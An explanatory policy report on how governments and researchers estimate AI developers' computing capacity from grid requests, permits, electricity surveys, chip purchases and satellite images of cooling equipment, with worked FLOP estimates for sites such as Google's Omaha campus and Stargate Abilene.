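# Compute, electricity and chip-purchase records as domestic evidence of AI capability

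## What the records measure, and what a government wants to know

Building and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, and as much electricity as a town or even a city uses. A company doing this work leaves records with outside parties when it applies to a utility for a grid connection, files permits with a county, buys or rents chips, and reports its larger commitments to investors. Governments and outside researchers use these records, which make up the company's footprint, to estimate how much computing power it has and, with much less certainty, how capable its AI is.

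Suppose officials suspect that a company has a model far stronger than any it has announced. They cannot test the model and have only records of the company's compute, electricity use and chip purchases. Such suspicions have some basis, because AI companies routinely use new models internally before releasing them. For example, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, estimated that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones as of early 2026. More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear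 unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies worry about their unreleased models.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to new models up to 30 days before a developer plans to share them with other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute points out that this covers models a company intends to release, and that it is unclear whether officials can examine one still under development. The institute's starkest example is Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, and the institute believes the government has no visibility into the company. For a company like that, records of compute, electricity and chip purchases may be most of the evidence officials have.

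### Chips, operations and megawatts

The models at issue are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or carry out a task. A model's capability is what it can do given suitable tools and enough inference.

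Both activities use compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the hardware capacity to do it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, but permits and purchase orders are evidence of hardware speed, while the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP.

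AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors built for this arithmetic. They work faster on less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of roughly 1×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1.98×10^15 on 8-bit numbers. Because companies own different mixtures of chips, Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI data centers, converts them all to H100-equivalents based on peak 8-bit speed.

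No job runs at the peak speed of its chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for training language models.

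Outsiders can seldom see a data center's chips, but they can often learn about its power. IT power is the electricity that the computers draw, leaving out cooling and other overhead. Total facility power runs 20–50% higher at the sites Epoch AI covers, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so "a 100-megawatt data center" can refer to IT power or total power, and to capacity or average consumption. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) called power capacity one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity, because operators hardly ever publish the speed of their hardware. They also warned that it is a coarse measure. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, so two buildings with the same power supply may differ in computing capacity if their hardware differs in age.

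### Two formulas

Someone who knows a model's design can estimate its training compute with a short formula, which Erben and colleagues set out:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and N counts only that part. In simpler "dense" models, all parameters are active.

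The 6 has a simple origin. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or four operations. Inference needs only the forward part, which gives the second formula:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Both formulas leave out some computation, notably a part that grows with the length of the text, but the omitted amount is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, the first formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A detailed count by Erben and colleagues came to 4.06×10^25 FLOP. The second formula gives about 8×10^11 FLOP per token for running the same model, so a single copy of a large model needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware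 that trained it.

Officials with outside records have neither N nor D, which companies tend to treat as trade secrets. They have to come at C from the hardware:

C = n × P × t × u

where n is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, t the length of the run in seconds and u the utilisation. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, that many chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8×10^25 operations. At 60% they would need about 45 days, and at 20% about 134. When developers disclose enough to try both methods, the answers typically agree to within a factor of two.

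That agreement is reassuring about C, the training compute, but officials could not work out the model's size from even a perfect estimate of C. The same compute could have trained a model half the size on twice the text, and that model would cost half as much to run.

### The case for watching compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early argument for using hardware in this way. The 19 researchers, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to see the importance of compute, but most later work builds on their version of the argument.

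"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) divides the technical inputs to AI development into data, algorithms and compute, and argues that only compute has a substantial physical presence. The paper calls compute detectable because a large cluster needs tens of thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a complicated process of permits and power allocation. It described such clusters as drawing up to dozens of megawatts; the largest sites that Epoch AI now lists exceed 1,000 megawatts. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speeds, while nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. A fourth advantage is the concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of firms make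 nearly all the advanced chips.

Detectability and quantifiability matter most to a government that wants evidence. Excludability has more to do with what the government could do next. Sastry and colleagues' first method for making AI development more visible was to use public information about compute to estimate what different actors' AI can do. They thought this information was good enough to identify which companies have a lot of compute, but too coarse to suffice by itself.

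The paper also acknowledges that finding an AI data center is not enough to identify the models inside it. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems. It would also require separating AI work from everything else that most data centers do. The paper makes a good case that large-scale compute is hard to hide. The claim that a company's compute shows how capable a particular unreleased model is would be much stronger, and it depends on several further inferences.

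### From a record to a capability

Those inferences form a chain of five steps:

1. A record shows that a site exists or that a purchase took place.
2. The site or purchase implies a certain number of chips.
3. The chips have a user.
4. The user has trained, or is running, some model on them.
5. The model has some level of capability.

For large facilities, the first two steps are the most reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, can mostly be found if nobody is hiding them, though a large, steady electricity load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter.

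Identifying who uses a site's chips is hard because one company may run the building, another may own the chips and a third may rent them. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, now rents capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in its catalogue and grades those attributions as confident, likely or speculative. An attribution can be speculative even where the chips' owner has its own lab, as in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, where Google owns the chips and Google DeepMind is the speculative user. Officials also can't assume that a large stock of AI chips belongs to a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google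 and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Even when officials know who is using the chips, they still have to work out what the chips are doing. A company with a very large cluster is usually not using it to train one very large model. Much of the world's AI compute goes to inference for customers. Within research and development, the final training run, which produces the finished model, takes a small share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and because experiments tend to keep chips less busy, the final run's share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher. The sample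 is small, but the final run took a minority of spending at all three companies.

The last step is to infer capability from the model. Anyone can test a released model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that a model used internally in secret is harder to monitor, and the methods they list include whistleblowers, leaks, interviews and espionage. Officials who have only compute, electricity and chip-purchase records must rely on the fact that models with more training compute generally tend to perform better, and Sastry and colleagues describe training compute as only a high-level proxy.

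Each kind of record provides evidence on only some of these steps. Grid requests and building permits help to establish that a site exists and how large it may become. Permits, satellite images, chip sales and financial filings help to estimate the number of chips, although sales figures may not show where the chips are. Cloud providers' records can identify a user. Measurements of a computer's power draw can help to show whether it is training a model or running one. Records of buildings, purchases and power supplies do not measure capability directly.

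Errors in one estimate also carry into the next. An imaginary site with an estimated 100 megawatts of IT power could power roughly 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 3.1×10^26 operations. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its estimates of IT power an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and utilisation might be anything from 20% to 60%. Combining those two ranges gives a total between 1.1×10^26 and 6.5×10^26, a sixfold range. If the final run might have used anywhere from a tenth to all of those operations, the range widens to nearly sixtyfold. An error about who used the site is worse than any of these, because every later estimate then describes the wrong company.

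The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, by Erben and colleagues' figures, so the two-month lead officials are looking for would correspond to about 1.3 times as much compute, if compute were the only source of the lead. That difference is smaller than the error in the estimate for even one well-documented site. Outside records might well reveal a tenfold jump in the scale of training, provided officials could also tell how much of the site's work went into a single model.

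## Grid requests, building permits and electricity surveys

Before chips arrive at a new AI data center in the United States, a utility must agree to supply the electricity, an air regulator must approve most generators, and the city or county often has a say over the building, its water and its taxes. Each office collects the information it needs for its own job, such as planning power lines or limiting pollution, and none asks which AI models the site will train.

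| Record | Who files it | Who holds it | When it appears | Contents | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Developer | Utility and grid operator | Often years before operation | Megawatts wanted, location, target date | Chips, workload, often the final user |
| Air permit | Owner of the generators | State or local air agency | Before installation, in principle | Make, output and fuel of each engine or turbine | Electricity the computers will draw |
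| Building permit | Owner or contractor | City or county | Before construction | Floor area, estimated cost, plans | Computers, often the tenant |
| Water permit or contract | Owner | City utility or state agency | Usually before operation | Volumes taken and discharged | Computing capacity |
| Tax agreement | Owner or developer | City, county or state | Before or early in construction | Promised investment, jobs, deadlines | Computing capacity |
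| Meter readings | Utility | Utility and sometimes grid operator | From the first day of grid supply | Electricity taken from the grid | Power generated on site, workload |

### Permits and local agreements

Air permits usually have the most engineering detail. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and a growing number burn gas in turbines for their everyday supply. The permit application lists each machine's rated output, fuel and expected running hours, because the regulator must calculate the site's maximum possible emissions. Virginia's environmental agency posts its data center air permits online. Researchers can add up the rated output of the backup generators to roughly estimate the load an owner wants to protect, and from that the number of chips. The total can be too high because owners install spares, or too low because some leave part of a site without backup.

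The owner is supposed to get the air permit first, but at Colossus, xAI's first large data center, in Memphis, Tennessee, it came about a year late. xAI began training there in July 2024, with gas turbines beside the building because the grid could not yet supply enough power. The company did not apply for a permit, for 15 turbines, until January 2025. It held that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. In March, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, photographed 35 turbines from the air, and in July the county health department granted the permit for 15. Anyone relying on air permits would have missed the turbines during the site's first months, and the utility's readings would have covered only grid power.

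Electricity generated on the customer's side of the meter, as at Colossus, is called behind-the-meter power and is the biggest gap in utility records. Air permits fill part of this gap if the owner burns fuel and applies on time, but solar panels and batteries need no air permit.

The Memphis application is also harder to find by company name because the applicant was an affiliate called CTC Property LLC. Meta likewise used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC for its very large site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Searching a permit database for the parent company's name may find nothing, though corporate registrations can sometimes connect such names to the parent.

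Records for a single site are also spread across different offices. In Memphis, the health department handled air pollution, the city-owned utility supplied electricity and water, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had to approve any load above 100 megawatts. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and their permit systems vary widely. Texas counties have little power to require building permits outside city limits, but the state requires owners to register most commercial building projects costing $50,000 or more for a disability-access review. These registrations are useful for finding AI data centers because they list each project's address, floor area, estimated cost and construction dates.

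Water records are a weaker guide to computing capacity because cooling systems vary widely in how much water they evaporate and how much they recirculate. They can also be hard to get, because local officials often sign non-disclosure agreements with data center developers. In 2021, The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop the newspaper The Oregonian from obtaining Google's water records, which the city regarded as a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water.

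Tax agreements sometimes help identify who will use a site. Texas exempts large data centers from some sales taxes, and each owner, operator or occupant that claims the exemption must register with the state. But the occupant may be a cloud company that rents its chips to an AI developer, in which case the developer's name need not appear.

Once a site has grid power, the utility's meter gives the most direct measurement of its electricity consumption. In Texas, meters for large customers record consumption every 15 minutes. Utilities keep these readings confidential, but federal agencies can sometimes compel their release. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a Drug Enforcement Administration subpoena for an Alaskan utility's records on three homes. The agency's subpoena power came from drug law, so officials seeking information about an unreleased AI model would need another legal basis.

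### The Texas queue

Interconnection requests, which are applications to connect a large electricity user to the grid, appear earlier than most of these records but are the least reliable guide to what will be built. The best-known example comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. Its chief executive told a state senate committee that in June 2026 ERCOT was tracking about 474 gigawatts (474,000 megawatts) of requests from large users, roughly 90% of it for data centers (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid is 85.5 gigawatts.

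ERCOT's large-load queue has grown far faster than anyone could build. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put it at 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 the following November. By late March 2026 it had reached 410 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). In April, ERCOT forecast that peak demand would reach about 368 gigawatts in 2032, with more than 250 of those coming from large projects (The Texas Tribune, 2026). But ERCOT itself thinks its forecasts are wrong because so many data centers are requesting connections prematurely, according to *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026).

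Developers have reasons to request more grid capacity than they will use. A place in the queue is valuable when capacity is scarce, and until recently it cost little. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site may apply in three places and build wherever power is available first, which adds 1,500 megawatts to the total requested. Some applicants have land but no tenant, and hope that a grid connection will attract one. Developers also tend to request power for a full campus that would take years to complete.

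About 1% of the requested capacity was operating in March 2026. *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, a compilation of ERCOT's slides by the website lli-radar, counts 9.0 gigawatts with approval to switch on and 3.9 gigawatts observed operating that month. Most of the requests were less than two years old and a large site takes time to build, so many of the remaining projects may be real but unfinished, and the queue figures don't show which ones are fictitious.

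Texas has tried to separate serious requests from speculative ones by requiring payments and disclosures. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to change or withdraw this one. ERCOT has also started to study requests in groups. For the first group, called Batch Zero, applicants whose loads still need study must post security of $50,000 per megawatt. A 1,000-megawatt site would need $50 million, which would deter a speculator with a land option but is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a finished AI site of that size costs.

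In Vegas's preliminary count of July 28, the first filter cut the pool from 688 projects totalling nearly 500 gigawatts to about 205 gigawatts, which was still 2.4 times the record demand. It excluded 315 projects (274 gigawatts) that had no qualifying study and another 47 (20 gigawatts) that had not submitted a computer model of how their load would behave during grid disturbances. Some of the excluded projects may simply have been too early to qualify.

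ERCOT also planned to check a sample of applicants for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with end users. These documents would be far more useful to an investigator than the request itself, because an equipment order shows that someone has committed money and an agreement with an end user could name the AI company. ERCOT publishes only totals, so officials would have to ask it or the local utility for the documents.

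### FERC's orders and the large-load register

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, but it has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas. Elsewhere it has begun to push for more consistent rules. In October 2025 the energy secretary told FERC to consider reforms for electricity users above 20 megawatts, according to FERC's guide to the case. On June 18, 2026, FERC opened proceedings covering all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). These operators cover the mid-Atlantic, the Midwest, the central plains, California, New York and New England.

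FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is addressed to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. It suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. PJM's existing rules appeared unjust or unreasonable to FERC because they lacked clear procedures for applications and studies, transparency about the cost of grid upgrades, and standard agreements for recovering that cost. The order gave PJM 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation and 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would change them. The order leaves out data centers that share a connection with a power plant, because a separate case covers them.

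FERC cited the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for the central plains, as an example of what could be done. The operator charges a nonrefundable $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed electrical study. Large users must also supply live data on their consumption, and the transmission company installs an instrument that takes frequent electrical measurements at the connection. These data could provide evidence of whether a site is training a model, which an interconnection request cannot show.

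PJM itself has no queue for large users. PJM (2026) describes a yearly review in which utilities submit the demand they expect, and 12 did so in September. Utilities must now report whether each project has a contract and ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. PJM counts near-term demand only where there is a firm commitment, such as a construction agreement. Its figures are therefore a better guide to what will be built than the Texas total, although they depend on customers disclosing duplicate requests truthfully.

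Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, quotes a filing in which the Department of Energy favoured being able to "continuously track" whether projects enter service, shrink or are cancelled. The department wanted to charge the right customers for new power plants. Such a record would also correct one of the main faults of a queue, which is that a request can stay in it long after the developer has lost interest.

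PJM's board proposed a mandatory register of large users in July 2026. The National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026) says the register would list customers whose electricity PJM could cut when the grid was under stress. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026) reports that FERC rejected most of the wider plan on October 9, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority. The register may have survived. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), says that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load register in PJM, but this account is secondhand and gives no docket number or date for the approval. Even if it did survive, a register built for power cuts would have no obvious need to record who rents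 the chips.

The grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large users together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand and cost transparency, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

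Grid connection queues and building permits show what developers intend to build. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, wants to measure how much electricity existing data centers use. Its regular electricity data come from ten surveys of companies that produce, transmit, deliver or sell power (EIA 2025), not from customers such as data center operators. The usual figure for data centers' national consumption, about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 or 4.4% of US electricity, is an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (CRS, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026).

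EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies on March 25, 2026. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, and asked each to report on at least one site. A letter from the agency's administrator to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026), describes the questions, which covered annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type of data center, its floor area and year of construction, its cooling, its servers, and the ratio of total power to IT power. No site had to answer every question. In the letter, the administrator promised a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, and a mandatory national survey after that.

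EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the Federal Register notice in detail. The form would go each year to every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s. EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking a little under nine hours to prepare. It plans to begin in 2027 with questions about 2026, and is taking comments until January 26, 2027. 商傳媒 adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

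The notice refers to energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" without listing specific questions, and Voltgrid News points out that it does not state whether companies must respond. EIA's April letter described a mandatory survey, so the omission may mean little. A voluntary survey would be of limited use for finding a company that did not want attention.

For officials interested in one AI company, the confidentiality rule may be the larger obstacle. EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 and publish only aggregates. That law restricts the answers to statistical use unless the company consents to another use, and an EIA employee who knowingly and unlawfully discloses them risks up to five years in prison. EIA warns companies on many of its other forms that it must give their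 individual answers to federal agencies that request them for official use. Under the 2018 law, a security official could not get an AI company's form just by asking EIA. Companies may answer more honestly as a result.

Even with the form, the official would learn little about what the computers were doing. A site that used 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year drew 100 megawatts on average. It might have run at 100 megawatts all year, or at 200 megawatts for six months and then stood idle. Either pattern could include a three-month training run, and so could a year spent mostly answering customers' questions. The report would also arrive after the year had ended, when the company might already have released the model.

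*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require the Energy Information Administration to collect separate figures for training and inference. This would be a large improvement, but operators would have to supply the split, and those that rent out their chips may not know what their customers run on them.

Congress has taken a different approach, using the existing surveys. It passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and President Trump signed it within days. Utilities will have to report electricity sold to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet from one of the bill's sponsors cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that they will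 do so on Form EIA-861, the annual survey in which they already report sales to homes, businesses and industry. This detail about the form is also secondhand, but it is consistent with the fact sheet.

The change could reveal more about individual sites than the new survey would. EIA publishes Form EIA-861 results by utility. If it does the same with the data center figures, the total for a small utility with only one data center will be that site's annual electricity purchases. The figures would still omit behind-the-meter power, and a large utility's total would combine dozens of sites.

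A follow-up bill could affect how companies describe their sites. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Senate passed it on December 3 and that a House vote was likely the following week. The bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide communications services from the new charges for grid upgrades. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might cover cloud companies and AI inference. If so, operators would have a financial reason to declare that a site runs models rather than trains them, and officials should treat such a declaration with some suspicion.

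### The cryptocurrency survey

EIA has tried once before to compel answers from the owners of large computer sites. In January 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal questionnaires, gave it emergency approval for a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, companies that run warehouses of specialised computers to earn digital money. EIA had argued that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the grid. The emergency approval let it skip the usual public comment.

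The trade group Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on February 22. The next day a federal judge in Waco, Alan Albright, temporarily halted the survey. He thought the miners were likely to show that EIA's evidence did not amount to an emergency. EIA settled about a week later, agreeing to drop the survey, destroy the answers it had received and publish a new proposal for comment.

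The court never decided whether EIA can compel a computer operator to answer. The agency has a fairly strong case that it can, because the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires companies engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide it with information. EIA has put Form EIA-872 out for comment, avoiding the mistake that ended the earlier survey. This takes longer, because after January EIA must send the form to the Office of Management and Budget and allow another 30 days for comment. Until the office approves the form, the Paperwork Reduction Act protects companies from penalties for ignoring it. Operators might also argue that detailed questions about servers, which would be the most useful for estimating compute, have little to do with energy.

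### The European duty to report

The European Union already requires what EIA is proposing, with a lower threshold. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers whose computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, except those used only for defence or civil protection. Rules that the European Commission issued in 2024 required operators to send their first reports by September 15 of that year and later reports by May 15 each year.

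Operators filling in the European form give the names of the owner and operator, the location, floor area, installed IT power, electricity and water use, and reuse of waste heat. They also report server and storage capacity, which is closer to a measure of compute than anything in a US utility's files. The information goes into a European database, but figures for individual sites are confidential and the public sees only totals. Like EIA's proposed survey, the European one is annual, and it does not separate training from inference. An operator that rents space to several companies reports on the data center as a whole and does not have to name its tenants.

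## Estimating a site's chips from permits and satellite images

US permits and utility files rarely list the chips inside an AI data center, so researchers infer them from the equipment outside. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is large and usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) introduced a public database based on this method, with 13 US sites. A year later, the database covered 99 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

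### From a satellite image to megawatts

The search for a site usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio.

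Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The generators look like plain containers in a neat row. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a grey slab covered with electrical equipment and cables, though in China it is often indoors.

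The researchers next identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few large ones and gets rid of heat by evaporating water. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI built a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

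IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

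These formulas give the capacity of a finished building, which may not be running yet. One sign that a building is running is parked cars in place of construction vehicles. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judges whether a campus in Inner Mongolia is running partly from the coloured smears that appear over cooling fans when they are turning, and from water vapour above the cooling towers.

### From megawatts to chips

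Once the researchers have an estimate of IT power, they divide it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other computer equipment:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The power per chip comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server, and IT overhead accounts for computer equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined.

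The formula works only if the researchers know the type of chip. When no company has disclosed it, they assume that the building contains whatever its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. A Google building that opened in early 2026 would get a mixture of the TPU generations called v6e and v7. The last step is the conversion to H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of each ÷ 1.979×10^15

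When a company reveals its chips, the calculation can go from chips to power instead. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses a stock-market filing in which SpaceX described the first computer cluster at its second Memphis site as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. Each GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster has 278,000 H100-equivalents.

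An error in the chip type can matter more than an error in the power. Epoch AI gives every building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the same 79 megawatts, but assumes newer chips in the later buildings:

| Omaha building | Estimated start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
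| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Google could also replace the chips in Building 1 with new ones, and the building might look the same from above.

A revised estimate can be mistaken for new construction. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the first three Omaha buildings held about 140,000 H100-equivalents, and by September it had raised its estimate for the same three buildings to 199,000. An official who saw only the two totals might have thought that Google had expanded the site by about 40% over the summer.

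### What the Omaha site could train

Omaha's three operating buildings have an estimated 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a peak speed of 3.93×10^20 eight-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, a plausible figure for training, the chips could perform this much calculation in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

3.93×10^20 × 0.35 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 1.2×10^27 FLOP

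The largest training run of publicly known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Omaha could therefore have done more than two runs of that size.

The calculation is no evidence that Google has trained such a model there, because capacity for large training runs is too common to indicate that any particular run took place. By the same arithmetic, any site with about 84,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, and more than 20 sites on Epoch AI's June list had already reached that size.

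The total is a ceiling because it assumes every chip on the site worked on one model for the whole 100 days. Google may have used many of them for experiments or for answering users' questions. The site probably has four generations of TPU, which would be awkward to combine in a single run. Epoch AI also counts neighbouring buildings as one data center whether or not a network joins their chips. A run that used 16-bit numbers would perform only about half as many operations.

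Building 3 holds more than half of the capacity. Epoch AI assumes it was operating by June 30 because a mid-May image showed little construction left to do. Without that building, the ceiling falls to about 5×10^26 FLOP.

The ceiling depends on the assumed utilisation and the length of the run. At 60% utilisation it would be 2.0×10^27. It also applies only to this site, and Google could spread one training run over several sites.

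### How accurate the estimates are

The Omaha site is a good test of the cooling model. In a satellite image of one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Under standard industry conversions, that flow corresponds to about 212 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

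The close match supports the estimate of cooling but not the estimate of IT power. By Epoch AI's formula, 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google building should support at least 175 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the 79 megawatts it lists for each building. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in its entry for the site. Google may have installed spare towers, but the IT power estimate for Omaha clearly depends on something besides a count of fans.

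Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. Some came from companies' direct statements and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building 103 megawatts of IT power, a figure reported by the site's developer, Crusoe. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 megawatts, which is exactly six times 103. This match is reassuring about the site's size, but it mostly shows that Oracle and Crusoe agree.

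The current total for Abilene, 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents, is less certain because it includes the last two buildings, for which Oracle had given no date. Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by early November, based on how long an earlier building took to go from a similar stage of construction to operation.

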